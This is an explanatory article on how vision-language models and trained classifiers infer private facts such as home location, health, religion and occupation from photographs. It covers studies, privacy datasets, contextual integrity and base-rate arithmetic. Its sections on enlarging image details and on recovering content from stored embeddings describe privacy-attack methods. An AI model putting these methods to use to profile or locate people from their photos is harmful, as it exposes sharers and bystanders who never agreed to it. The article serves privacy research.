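# What Photographs Reveal About People: Inferring Private Information from Scenes, Activities and Clothing

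## What does it mean to infer something private from a photograph?

Inferring private information from photographs means working out facts about people, such as where they live, what they earn or what they believe, from what the pictures show. Friends, detectives and journalists have long done this by eye. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, now do it cheaply for anyone with internet access.

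*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduces its experiment on photographs from the forum site Reddit with a picture of a dormitory room. Nobody is visible, but the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team from Wisconsin, hangs on the wall. Someone might well post such a picture on Reddit under a pseudonym to ask how to arrange the furniture. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, recognised the logo and correctly placed the occupant in Wisconsin.

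The picture shows a student room with a Packers logo on a banner. It suggests that whoever lives there supports the team and, because supporters tend to come from near their team, lives or once lived in Wisconsin. It doesn't reveal the occupant's name, age or university. The banner may belong to a roommate, or it may have been a present. The occupant may also have grown up in Wisconsin and gone to college in Oregon, in which case the room is in Oregon. Tömekçe and colleagues allow for this when they write of a high probability of "living or having lived" in the state. The model's answer, at least in the shortened form they print, gives "Location: Wisconsin, USA" without qualification.

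A cue is anything visible in an image that bears on a fact about a person, such as the banner, a uniform or a hospital bed. A private attribute is a fact about a person that an image may disclose, such as the student's home state or someone's occupation, religion, health or income. Attribute inference means concluding that a person has a private attribute from cues that do not state it outright. The conclusion can be false and still count as an inference. A private attribute need not be secret, since everyone on the corridor may know where the student comes from.

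### Metadata, faces and memorised data

A digital photograph often carries data that isn't visible in the image, such as the time, the camera model and sometimes GPS coordinates. Deleting the GPS tag stops anyone from looking up the location there, but a street sign or a recognisable skyline can still reveal it. Geolocation here means estimating where on Earth a photograph was taken from its visible content alone. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report by the campaigning organisation Privacy International with several universities, warns that widely available models can do this after the GPS data has been removed, and that most people are unaware of it.

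Face recognition compares a face with stored faces and returns a match, perhaps with a name attached. Attribute inference instead yields facts about a person, who may never be named and whose face need not be in the picture. Recognition can aid inference, because a name can lead to other records, but a model that refuses to identify anyone could still place the dormitory in Wisconsin. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, which covers GPT-4V's early use in 2023, already lists person identification and "health status inference" as separate concerns. An older research field, human attribute recognition, uses models to classify the age, sex or dress of a person in view. Tömekçe and colleagues wanted to measure inference from other evidence, so they looked mainly for pictures without people.

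A third mistake is to confuse inference with memorisation. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, including personal details, and for years this was the main privacy worry about them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues studied inference instead. They gave models text written by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) applies the same distinction to images.

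The distinction between inferring a fact and recalling it matters for the remedy. Removing a student's records from the training data stops a model from reproducing them, but the model can still draw conclusions from a photograph that the student posts tomorrow. In practice, the distinction is a little less clear. GPT-4V must have learned from its training data that the Packers play in Green Bay, although it did not need any memory of this particular student. And if a picture was already on the web when developers trained a model, we cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether the model inferred the fact or recalled it.

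### Two ways of sorting what a photograph discloses

In *Privacy Intelligence*, a survey of research on image sharing in social networks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) sort private information by where it is found. Observable privacy covers sensitive content that a viewer sees directly, such as faces, licence plates and location signs. Inferential privacy covers what a viewer can work out, such as which event a picture shows, based on the location and people's clothing. Contextual privacy covers camera metadata, captions, tags and social facts about the picture, such as two people both having a claim to it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also count facial age and sexual orientation as inferential, on the ground that machines deduce them accurately where human viewers cannot, though both would belong in that category even if the machines were inaccurate.

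Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, sort by how a viewer gets to the fact. They needed definitions for the 68 labels of VISPR, their dataset of about 22,000 photographs, and they named three routes:

- Direct: the image states the attribute in so many words, as an identity card states gender.
- Visual: the viewer sees it from cues, as when someone judges gender from clothing or facial features.
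- Reasoning: the viewer needs a further step, such as working out family relationships from the age differences between several people.

Researchers still use VISPR's definitions of privacy attributes. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) tests VLMs on all of these attributes, giving the models the same instructions that human annotators received.

The two schemes only partly overlap. Liu and colleagues put licence plates and faces in the same class, although a viewer reads a plate and recognises a face. Orekondy and colleagues leave out captions and metadata because their routes start from the image. A passport is fairly easy to classify under either scheme, so three less clear-cut cases are a better test.

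If a photograph shows a pill bottle with a readable label, a viewer can observe the drug's name directly. The sensitive fact is the illness, which the viewer has to infer. That inference can be wrong because many drugs treat more than one condition, and the bottle may belong to someone else in the house. VISPR's definition of "medical history" covers any photograph of medicine or prescriptions, so an annotator can tag the photograph without knowing either the patient or the disease.

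A photograph can show a headscarf, but the wearer's religion has to be inferred. VISPR assigns "religion" to a person who appears with a recognisable religious symbol, in religion-specific clothing or at a religious location. An annotator who decides that a scarf is religion-specific has already made an inference, though the term "visual" makes this easy to miss. People also cover their heads out of custom, for warmth, or after losing their hair to chemotherapy. The location criterion has the same weakness, since a tourist in a cathedral would meet it.

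The clinic waiting room is the hardest case. VISPR's "medical treatment" attribute requires an injury or some indication that the person has been admitted to a hospital. Someone sitting in a waiting room shows neither, so on a strict reading the photograph discloses nothing about health. If a sign on the wall names a fertility clinic, most viewers will conclude that the person is a patient, and they will be wrong if the person is there to accompany a friend or do repairs. A caption reading "fingers crossed" would make that conclusion much safer, and the caption falls under what Liu and colleagues call contextual privacy. Orekondy and colleagues found that their 2017 models did well on medical treatment because the attribute occurs together with scenes such as hospitals, so a classifier might apply the label based on the room alone.

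Both schemes work better on single claims than on whole photographs. The same photograph may suggest that a bottle contains a certain drug and that a person has a certain disease, but inferring the disease takes more reasoning, and the two claims have different chances of error. Models have also changed most in their ability to reason. The 2017 models could not recognise personal relationships or tell who owned a vehicle, which require combining several cues. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark that covers 36 attributes and more than 50 vision-language models, concludes that the privacy risk now comes more from reasoning than from perception alone.

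### Visible to everyone, and still private

Friends who visit the dormitory can see the banner, and so can someone delivering a pizza, but it may still reveal something private. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that information can raise privacy concerns even when other people can easily see it. She gives the example of a man going about his day. One passer-by sees him in chinos and a blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's progress with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of these observations threatens him much, and each observer has only a fragment. Once somebody collects the fragments in a database, they form an ordered and permanent account that no single observer had.

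Nissenbaum calls this kind of wrong a violation of contextual integrity. The theory holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. ("Contextual" has a different sense in Liu and colleagues' third category.) A later summary, *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007), divides such a norm into three parts: the type of information, the actors, and the transmission principle. The actors are the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, each in a role such as patient or employer. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, with consent, or under compulsion, as with a witness in court. For example, asking about marital status breaks a norm when a bank is interviewing a candidate for a manager's job, but not when two people are on a date.

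She applies this to electronic road tolls, whose defenders argued that drivers are already in public view. A toll collector who took cash kept at best a fleeting memory of a car. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a central database, which links it to past trips and credit card details and stores it, so the same drive now produces a different flow of information. The same reasoning applies to the dormitory photograph. The student showed some furniture to people who might give advice. A stranger who runs the picture through a model and records "Wisconsin" next to the student's pseudonym has changed the type of information, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared.

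Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, apply the theory to photographs, treating the person who shares the picture as the sender and the third party who queries a model as the recipient. In their example, a model may freely locate a picture of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas, because anyone who posts a landmark presumably means to show where they are. It should decline to locate a picture of a political protest, because the answer could expose the participants. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that people agree on such norms. Two annotators each judged how precisely a model should locate 200 images, and their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, both had been trained, and they followed guidelines under which the model should abstain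 in several scenarios, including those involving politically sensitive events and children. The result therefore shows that people can apply such norms consistently, but not that the public shares them.

Nissenbaum concedes that her theory leans towards the status quo because it measures new practices against old norms. She treats a violation as a warning that a practice needs scrutiny, not as a final verdict. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson poses a more direct challenge. She held that people who leave a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it have waived their right over it, even if they did so by accident. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), who reject this position in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, extend its logic to a photograph of someone at high school. A viewer might work out which school it was, how happy the person looked and what company they kept. If the person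 has lost the right over the photograph, they seem to have lost the right over those facts too.

They reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally, so facts stay protected if people did not know others could infer them and would not have wanted them public. They have in mind cases like Samaritans Radar, an app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted the author's followers. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public, but nine days after the launch it withdrew the app for good in response to a public outcry.

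The reply fits the dormitory well, since a student asking about furniture is unlikely to have realized that the banner could reveal where they live. It fits less well as more people learn what models can do with a background, because someone who knows this and posts the picture anyway is closer to Thomson's careless owner. A duty not to infer also seems odd, because a football fan who sees the logo can hardly help thinking of Wisconsin. It seems more reasonable to ask people not to run the query on purpose, store the result or pass it on, and contextual integrity is most useful for assessing those steps.

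### Whose privacy is at stake

The people who take a photograph, appear in it and decide to share it are often different, though discussions of photo privacy tend to assume they are one person. Liu and colleagues give the example of Alice, who posts holiday pictures of herself with her partner Bob and restricts them to people who know her. This setting reflects only her preferences, and Bob may not want everyone she knows to learn that they are a couple. Any of her contacts can also forward the pictures to strangers.

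Bystanders have even less say. Of the 1,200 images that Yang and colleagues collected, 30.8% are categorized as "background bystander", 30.3% show people who happen to be in the foreground, and 15.0% are selfies or posed portraits. They selected the images for sensitive content, so these proportions don't represent an ordinary photo album. Only 0.2% of the images are categorized as indoor private spaces, so the collection barely tests rooms like the dormitory, although images of rooms with people in them may be in other categories.

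A photograph also reveals something about the photographer, if only where they stood, and photographers are not reliable judges of what they give away. Orekondy and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be sharing certain images and, separately, how much they would mind disclosing the same kind of information. For family photographs and cars with visible licence plates, people underestimated the risk relative to their own stated privacy preferences.

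The inference may also be about the owner of the room. A guest at a party photographs a friend in front of the host's shelf, with the pill bottle on it. The host did not take the picture, does not appear in it and may never see it. A similar problem can arise in the dormitory. If two students share the room, one may have posted the photograph and the other hung up the banner, and a viewer then attributes "Wisconsin" to the wrong student.

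## How does a model get from pixels to a claim about a person?

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. No single number represents a banner, a uniform or a hospital bed. Until about 2023, researchers mostly used trained classifiers to infer attributes from these numbers. Classifiers learn each attribute from photographs that people have labelled for it. Vision-language models (VLMs) can also answer questions about attributes that nobody labelled in advance, because they combine what they detect in the picture with what they have learned from text.

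### Trained classifiers

A classifier first condenses the image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In 2010s systems, a convolutional neural network (CNN) did this by sliding small filters over the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, and its later layers respond to larger patterns such as faces or beds. Labelled private photographs are scarce, so developers usually first trained the CNN on a different task, such as naming the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images. Tonge and Caragea (2019), in *Image Privacy Prediction Using Deep Neural Networks*, took feature vectors from four such networks and passed them to a separate classifier that sorted Flickr photographs into private and public. They also retrained the networks on the privacy labels. Overall performance hardly changed, but the retrained networks found more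 of the private images.

To score an attribute, the classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. Each attribute has its own weights and sigmoid, so a photograph can score high on "face", "religion" and "medical treatment" at once. Orekondy and colleagues used this design for the 68 labels of VISPR, whose photographs average about five labels each. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until photographs with a label tend to score high on it and the rest score low.

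The developer then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the system reports every attribute that scores above it. A lower threshold finds more of the photographs that have the attribute but also flags more that don't. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the attribute is about as common in the photographs being classified as in the training set. Orekondy and colleagues searched for extra pictures of rare attributes, so these attributes are more common in VISPR than in ordinary albums, where a classifier trained on VISPR will tend to score them too high.

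The score also applies to the image as a whole, not to anyone in it. A high score for "medical treatment" means that the photograph resembles others that annotators gave that label. If there are four people in the picture, the output doesn't show which one is the patient. A reader or another program then turns the score into a claim about a person.

### Combining scenes, objects and clothing

Instead of relying on one vector for the whole picture, a developer can run several recognisers and feed their results into a final classifier. Stoidis and Cavallaro (2022), in *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor*, built a system of this type. It labels photographs as private or public, but a developer could train the same design on another label, such as occupation. Suppose the photograph shows two people posing indoors, one of them in a tie:

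1. A scene recogniser gives the photograph 365 scores, one for each type of place it knows. An extra layer condenses them into two numbers, one for "private" and one for "public".
2. An object detector counts what it finds in each of its 80 categories: two persons, one tie, and zero for nearly everything else.
3. A graph network combines these numbers. Each object category is a node, and a link joins two categories if they appear together in a training photograph. The nodes exchange numbers along the links for several rounds, so that the tie can affect how much the two persons count.
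4. The final layers produce a score for "private" and a score for "public", and the higher one becomes the label.

Clothing enters this system only because "tie" happens to be one of the detector's categories. Stoidis and Cavallaro expected ties to be a sign of public events. A dedicated clothing recogniser would add more numbers to the list, perhaps one for scrubs and one for a clerical collar.

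In their tests, scene information alone gave an accuracy of 81.5%, object counts alone gave 80.7%, and the two together gave 83.3%. Labelling every photograph "public" would have given 75.8%, so the best result improved on that by only 7.5 percentage points.

The graph seems to contribute very little. In *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities*, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) compared several retrained variants of the system with a version that used only the scene scores. The scene-only version has 732 trained parameters (365 weights for each of the two outputs, plus two constants). They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on private images and its accuracy on public images. On PrivacyAlert, a dataset of Flickr photographs, the scene-only version reached 75.39% and the best graph version 75.43%. A version of an older graph model with about 464 million parameters reached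 70.88%. One likely reason the graph adds so little is that the detector found at most one category of object in about 70% of the photographs, which left little to connect.

The scene-only version had learned to treat bathrooms as private, so it wrongly labelled a picture of a toy toilet as private. It also wrongly labelled a picture of a family with children around a kitchen table as public. A classifier can do fairly well by learning which kinds of places go with a label, but those associations are weak support for a claim about a particular person in the place.

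### Vision-language models

A VLM also turns the image into vectors, but it keeps many of them and passes them to a language model. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. It then updates every vector with information from the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that this lets the vectors capture both local details and the overall structure. A small component called a projector converts the vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model takes these together with the tokens of the user's question and produces its answer one token at a time. *Hawkeye* (2026), which applies VLMs to illegible text, describes this sequence of encoder, projector and language model as the standard recipe.

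*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into tokens. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches leaves 256 visual tokens, so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. On a fridge door, a note 50 pixels wide may be represented by a single token that also covers the magnet holding it up.

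After a model recognises the Packers logo in the dormitory photograph, it still has to recall where the Packers play. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps on 14 VLMs released by the spring of 2025. They showed each model a picture, asked it to name the main thing in it, and discarded the picture if the answer was wrong. Then they asked a factual question about the thing shown, such as who invented it. For comparison, they put the same question in words alone to the language model on which the VLM was built or, for models trained on images from the start, to the VLM itself. Eleven of the 14 did worse with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 30% to 19%, while GPT-4o fell only from 77% to 73%. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recalls a fact about Stonehenge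 when given the name but not when given a photograph.

Venhoff and colleagues traced the failure to timing. A language model looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but in the weaker VLMs, a recognisable representation of the thing formed only in the middle or later layers, after the lookup normally happens. When the researchers copied the missing early-layer results from the text-only model into the VLM, they recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, against 16% when they copied them to random positions. Prompting the models to reason in writing first also helped, and GPT-4o then scored 79% both with and without pictures. Once a model has written "Green Bay Packers", it can continue from the name as if a user had typed it. Current models commonly reason this way before answering, so the gap is probably a poor guide to what they can do.

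These tests leave out a further step, in which the model goes from a fact about the team (the Packers play in Wisconsin) to a conclusion about the student.

### Why nobody has to label each attribute

A trained classifier has one output for each attribute its developers chose. To add trade union membership, they would have to collect relevant photographs, pay people to label them, and retrain the classifier. Orekondy and colleagues began with 104 candidate attributes and dropped some, such as insurance details, because they could not find enough pictures.

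A VLM's user chooses which attribute to infer by asking about it. Developers train the image encoder largely on captioned pictures from the web, and the language model on ordinary text. The training data doesn't need labels such as "lives in Wisconsin", because the captions connect a team's logo with its name and the text connects the team with its state. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. Researchers still need labelled photographs to measure how often the answers are right.

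VLMs are convenient, but they can be less accurate than specialized classifiers. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) compared three open VLMs, now a few generations old, with classifiers built to tell private photographs from public ones. The best of the three VLMs, a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on PrivacyAlert, slightly below the scene-only classifier's 75.4%. The LLaVA model took about half a second per image, while the classifier took less than a hundredth of a second on a weaker graphics card.

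The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. When Baia and colleagues asked whether an image was likely to contain private information, LLaVA flagged 89% of the private photographs. When they asked it to imagine being about to upload the picture to a social network, it flagged 52%. Another model gave no clear answer to the first question for 88% of the images. This makes a VLM harder to adjust than a classifier, whose threshold a developer can move by a known amount, because the effect of a change in wording is hard to predict.

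### What enlarging a detail adds

Tömekçe and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V could sometimes locate a relevant detail in a photograph without being able to read it. In one photograph of a kitchen, it gave the coordinates of a box around a document. A program cropped the photograph to that box and sent the enlarged piece back to the model, which recognised a tax form from Colorado. The researchers automated this process to enlarge three regions per photograph, each covering 16% of the image. The enlargements made some inferences moderately more accurate.

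Cropping a picture to one region can give the model more detail about it. In Gemma 3, a region that covers 16% of the picture gets about 41 of the 256 tokens. If the same region fills the whole input, it gets all 256, and each token covers about 22 by 22 pixels of the uncropped input instead of 56 by 56. Enlarging a small picture adds tokens without adding detail, so cropping helps only if the original file is sharper than the version the encoder receives, which is normal for phone cameras.

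Some newer designs do part of this automatically. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) split a large photograph into as many as 12 tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole, so a higher-resolution image gets more tokens. Either way, extra resolution can change the type of evidence available. A model might infer a likely country from kitchen appliances, but it can read the name of a state on a legible tax form, although the form may belong to a visitor.

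### From a cue to a probability

A model can recognise a cue correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. How far a cue should move us depends on how common the attribute is and how often the cue appears without it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 3% of adults are health workers, and that scrubs appear in 30% of health workers' photographs and in 0.5% of other people's. A hospital-style lanyard appears in 40% of health workers' photographs and 8% of other people's, which makes it five times likelier among health workers. Now take one photograph each from 100,000 adults:

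| What the photograph shows | Health workers | Other people | Share who are health workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 3,000 | 97,000 | 3% |
| Scrubs | 900 | 485 | 65% |
| Scrubs and a lanyard | 360 | 39 | 90% |

Scrubs are 60 times more likely to appear in a health worker's photograph than in anyone else's, yet more than a third of the people in scrubs are not health workers, because only 3% of the population are. That 3% is the base rate, the share of a population that has an attribute before anyone considers a cue. It depends on where the photographs come from. If they came from a forum where 60% of members are health workers, the probability that someone in scrubs is a health worker would be about 99%.

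The calculation is shorter with odds, which start at 3 to 97. Scrubs multiply them by 60 and the lanyard by 5, which gives 900 to 97, or about 90%. This is Bayes' theorem, and a sigmoid classifier can do the same arithmetic by adding logarithms instead of multiplying odds. The classifier's constant then represents the base rate, and each weight represents the strength of a cue.

The 30% is the probability that a health worker is wearing scrubs, and the 65%, which is easily confused with it, is the probability that someone wearing scrubs is a health worker. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, calculated both quantities for objects and rooms. For a stove, they would be the share of kitchens that contain a stove and the share of stove pictures that show a kitchen. They then showed two VLMs a single object on a grey background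 and asked which of eight types of scene it came from. The models were right 59% and 53% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In about 85% of cases they named a scene in which the object does occur. The best predictor of a right answer was the share of the object's pictures that come from the scene, so the models seem to pick up how exclusively an object belongs to a place.

Even when the VLMs misidentified the object, they named the right scene in 42% and 31% of cases. This is a reason for caution about the explanations VLMs give for their answers. An explanation such as "I see scrubs, so this is a health worker" may not describe how the model reached its conclusion.

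#### When cues are not independent

The step from 65% to 90% assumes that the two cues are independent within each group. Among people who aren't health workers, for example, those in scrubs must be no more likely than the rest to wear a lanyard. This assumption fails at a fancy-dress party, because a doctor costume often comes with a badge. Suppose that 32% of the people in scrubs who aren't health workers wear a lanyard, instead of 8%. About 155 of them then show both cues, along with the 360 health workers, so the lanyard raises the probability from 65% to 70% instead of 90%.

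Counting one cue twice is worse. If someone treats two photographs of the same person in the same scrubs on the same afternoon as separate evidence, the calculated probability rises from 65% to 99%, although the second photograph adds no new information. Dependence between cues can also strengthen a case. If costumes never included a lanyard, scrubs with a lanyard would be better evidence than simple multiplication suggests.

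A classifier can partly correct for overlap between cues, because training sets all its weights together and divides the weight among cues that usually occur together. The correction works only if the cues overlap in new photographs as they did in the training set. When a VLM lists five cues for its answer, the reader cannot check whether it has allowed for the overlap between them.

### Rare attributes

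Suppose now that an attribute has a base rate of 0.1%, and that a test flags 95% of the people who have it and clears 95% of those who don't. These numbers are invented too. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the attribute, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. About 2% of the 5,090 people it flags have the attribute.

A person flagged by the test is nearly 20 times more likely to have the attribute than someone picked at random, but the flag is still wrong 98 times out of 100. For half of the flagged people to have the attribute, the test could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,050. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.9% of the time.

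Baia and colleagues' results show the same effect with real photographs. A quarter of the images in their PrivacyAlert test set were private. LLaVA found 89% of these, but only 41% of the images it flagged were private. According to Xompero and Cavallaro, the dataset's creators had reduced the number of public photographs for each private one from nine to three. If LLaVA made errors at the same rates on the original mix, only about 19% of the images it flagged would be private. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, therefore cannot be carried over from a test set to a population in which the attribute is much rarer.

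### What stored embeddings can leak

Classifiers and VLMs both compute vectors before they produce an answer, and many services store such vectors. An image embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes a whole image. Models compute embeddings so that similar images get similar lists, which makes photographs easy to search. A company might delete the photographs and keep only the embeddings, assuming that a list of numbers reveals nothing.

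Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, tested this assumption on embeddings from four models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's CLIP. Their imagined attacker has the embeddings but neither the photographs nor access to the inside of the model that produced them. The attack has three stages:

- The attacker takes some other images whose embeddings are available both from the unknown model and from a familiar one, and fits a linear map from the first set of numbers to the second.
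- A program applies the map to the stolen embeddings and looks up the descriptive tags that lie closest to each result.
- A language model writes the tags up as a caption. An image generator can also draw a rough picture from the converted embedding, which a VLM then describes.

The attack rarely recovered the exact tags, scoring below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did much better on the general content, scoring between about 0.75 and 0.88 for the type of scene. With some of the VLMs, it did poorly on relations between objects, such as who is holding what. Embeddings are useful because similar pictures have similar numbers, but this also means that anyone who knows what the neighbouring pictures show can guess what this one shows.

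Chen and colleagues used everyday photographs and did not try to infer private attributes. They also scored the recovered scenes against what the same VLM had found in the original image, so the figures measure how well two descriptions agree, not their accuracy. Still, if someone can tell from an embedding that a deleted photograph showed a hospital ward, they can start to infer things about the patient. A single vector is much less likely to preserve a name on a wristband.

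Storing more vectors per image preserves more information. Some document search systems keep about a thousand for each page, one per patch. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator to redraw pages from these vectors alone. It recovered 47% of the words, and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which are often the sensitive part. This matters for photographs of letters, prescriptions or identity papers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) raises the same concern about text, where an organisation that keeps only embeddings to minimise its data may be storing recoverable content.

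Merging vectors from different parts of the page, or storing all the vectors in random order, cut the recovered words to about 8%. But the randomly ordered vectors still carried traces of their positions on the page, and a second model used these to put most pages back in order. The redrawn page was then again enough to pick out the original from more than 19,000 others in 93.5% of cases. The researchers found no comparable way to get around merging.

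## Which datasets are used to study this, and what do their labels mean?

In some datasets, annotators decide only whether a photograph as a whole is private or public. In others, they record which private attributes or objects it shows. Annotators usually don't know the people in the pictures. Each label is what an annotator concluded from looking at a photograph, so a model that reproduces every label may still be wrong about the person.

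### Private or public

PicAlert, released in 2012, contains photographs from four months in early 2010 on the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to Xompero and Cavallaro, its 81 annotators, who were aged 10 to 59 and included graduate students in computer science, labelled the photographs in a game that showed them five at a time. They were told to label a photograph private if it had to do with "the private sphere (like self portraits, family, friends, your home)" or showed something "you would not share with the entire world", such as a private email. Everything else was public, and annotators could mark a picture as undecidable.

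Each published PicAlert image was labeled by at least two people, at least 75% of whom agreed. If only two people labeled an image, both must have given the same answer. This rule removes mistakes, but it also removes photographs on which people sincerely disagree, which are probably the hardest to classify. A classifier will tend to do better on PicAlert than on an ordinary album as a result.

PrivacyAlert, from 2022, has about 6,800 Flickr photographs. Its creators searched for keywords in ten categories, including violence, medical matters, religion or culture, and "unorganized home". They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 20,000 of the results. Three workers labeled each image in one half, and five labeled each image in the other. The workers had to imagine that they had taken the photographs, knew the people in them, and were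 about to upload them to a social network, and then judge whether the images were "private or public in nature". They chose from four answers, ranging from not uploading the picture to sharing it with anyone online, but the published labels are only "private" and "public".

PicAlert's annotators applied a given definition of "private" to each photograph, while PrivacyAlert's workers predicted whether they would share it themselves. A photograph of an untidy bedroom is private by PicAlert's definition because it shows part of someone's home, but a PrivacyAlert worker who is happy to post such pictures can label it public.

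PrivacyAlert reports that some workers were inattentive or inaccurate, and that similar-looking pictures sometimes had different labels. Xompero and Cavallaro add examples that look wrong to them, such as photographs of children labelled public. Some of these labels may be mistakes, but a parent who regularly posts pictures of their children could have meant that answer. The published labels give no way to tell a careless answer from an unusual preference.

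Other researchers combined PicAlert with part of VISPR to make the Image Privacy Dataset (IPD), which has 34,562 photographs, about a third of them private. To get more private images, they added VISPR photographs with any of 32 chosen attributes and labelled them all private. The two sources had followed different rules. For example, VISPR's creators had discarded watermarked, historic and poor-quality pictures, but PicAlert's had not. Since every VISPR photograph in IPD is labelled private, a classifier could improve its score by learning to recognise which collection a picture came from.

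### How VISPR's creators chose and applied their labels

VISPR's labels are meant to identify what is private in a photograph. Orekondy and colleagues found no standard list of private attributes, so they compiled one. They started from guidelines on personal information under the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive and the US Privacy Act of 1974. They added attributes from the rules on sharing personal information at sites such as Twitter, Reddit and Flickr, and a few more after looking through pictures that people post there. They reached the final 68 partly by merging similar candidates, such as home and work phone numbers. One of the 68 labels, "safe", marks photographs to which none of the other 67 applies.

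Three annotators first labelled 10,000 photographs chosen at random from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million Flickr images. They ticked every attribute that applied or marked that they were unsure. The team discarded the photographs marked unsure and those in which most of the text was not in English. To find more examples of uncommon attributes, the team searched OpenImages by its existing labels, but 37 attributes still had fewer than 40 photographs each. The team then searched Flickr by keyword and took 50 pictures of credit cards from Twitter. The finished dataset has 22,167 photographs and 115,742 labels. The most common label applies to 10,460 photographs and the rarest to 44.

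Each annotator labelled a separate set of photographs, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. The team did recheck the photographs for attributes that were uncommon or that people considered sensitive.

About a third of the attributes concern clothing, place or activity:

- **Clothing:** traditional clothing, such as a sari or dirndl; occupation, which requires a distinctive uniform; and nationality, religion, education history, general opinion and political opinion, for which clothing is one of several accepted signs.
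- **Place:** visited landmark; complete or partial visited location; and complete or partial home address.
- **Activity:** sports; hobbies; culture, which includes festivals and concerts; personal occasions such as weddings; work occasions; legal involvement, such as an arrest or a court hearing; and the date or time of an activity. Three further labels cover people competing in team sports, watching an event or rallying for a shared cause.

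The place labels depend heavily on text in the image. "Visited landmark" covers business names and street signs as well as famous sights, and the other four require an address, a street or city name, or a screenshot of a GPS position. Architecture, vegetation and furniture don't count, although a model can use all of them to work out where a photo was taken. *VPD-100K* (2026), a newer dataset with 33 labels, also relies on text, since its four location labels are for signs on stores, schools, communities and streets.

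The dormitory photograph with the Packers logo would therefore probably be "safe" in VISPR, because it shows no person and no address. The label means that no item on the list applies, but a model may still infer something private from the photograph. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* took its pictures with weaker cues, such as hints about location or lifestyle, from VISPR's "safe" photographs.

Some attributes have names that imply more than their definitions establish. "Vehicle ownership" applies to any photograph of a person riding a motor vehicle, including a passenger in a taxi. "Sexual orientation" applies when two people appear in an intimate setting, and "marital status" when someone wears an engagement ring. These rules let an annotator decide quickly and consistently from the picture alone. However, a classifier trained on the "vehicle ownership" labels learns to recognise people in vehicles,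 whether or not they own them.

### How well classifiers reproduce VISPR's labels

Orekondy and colleagues measured their classifiers by average precision. For each attribute, a program sorts the test photographs from highest to lowest classifier score, then works down the list. At each point it calculates the precision so far and the recall, which is the share of all photographs with the attribute that it has reached. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 100 if every photograph with the attribute ranks above every photograph without it.

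The best classifier in 2017, a convolutional neural network called ResNet-50 that was retrained on VISPR, had a mean average precision of 47.45 over the 68 labels. Without that retraining, a separate classifier trained on the network's feature vectors scored 40.50. Sorting the photographs at random would give about 8, because the average label applies to about 8% of the test photographs. The mean gives every label the same weight, although one applies to 3,781 of the 8,000 test photographs and another to only 12.

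The classifier did well on medical treatment, which it could pick up from hospital scenes, and on tickets and passports, which also go with recognisable scenes such as airports. It also did well on faces, age and gender. It missed small details, including tattoos, wedding rings and a credit card in a child's hand, and confused student cards with driving licences. It could not recognise relationships between people.

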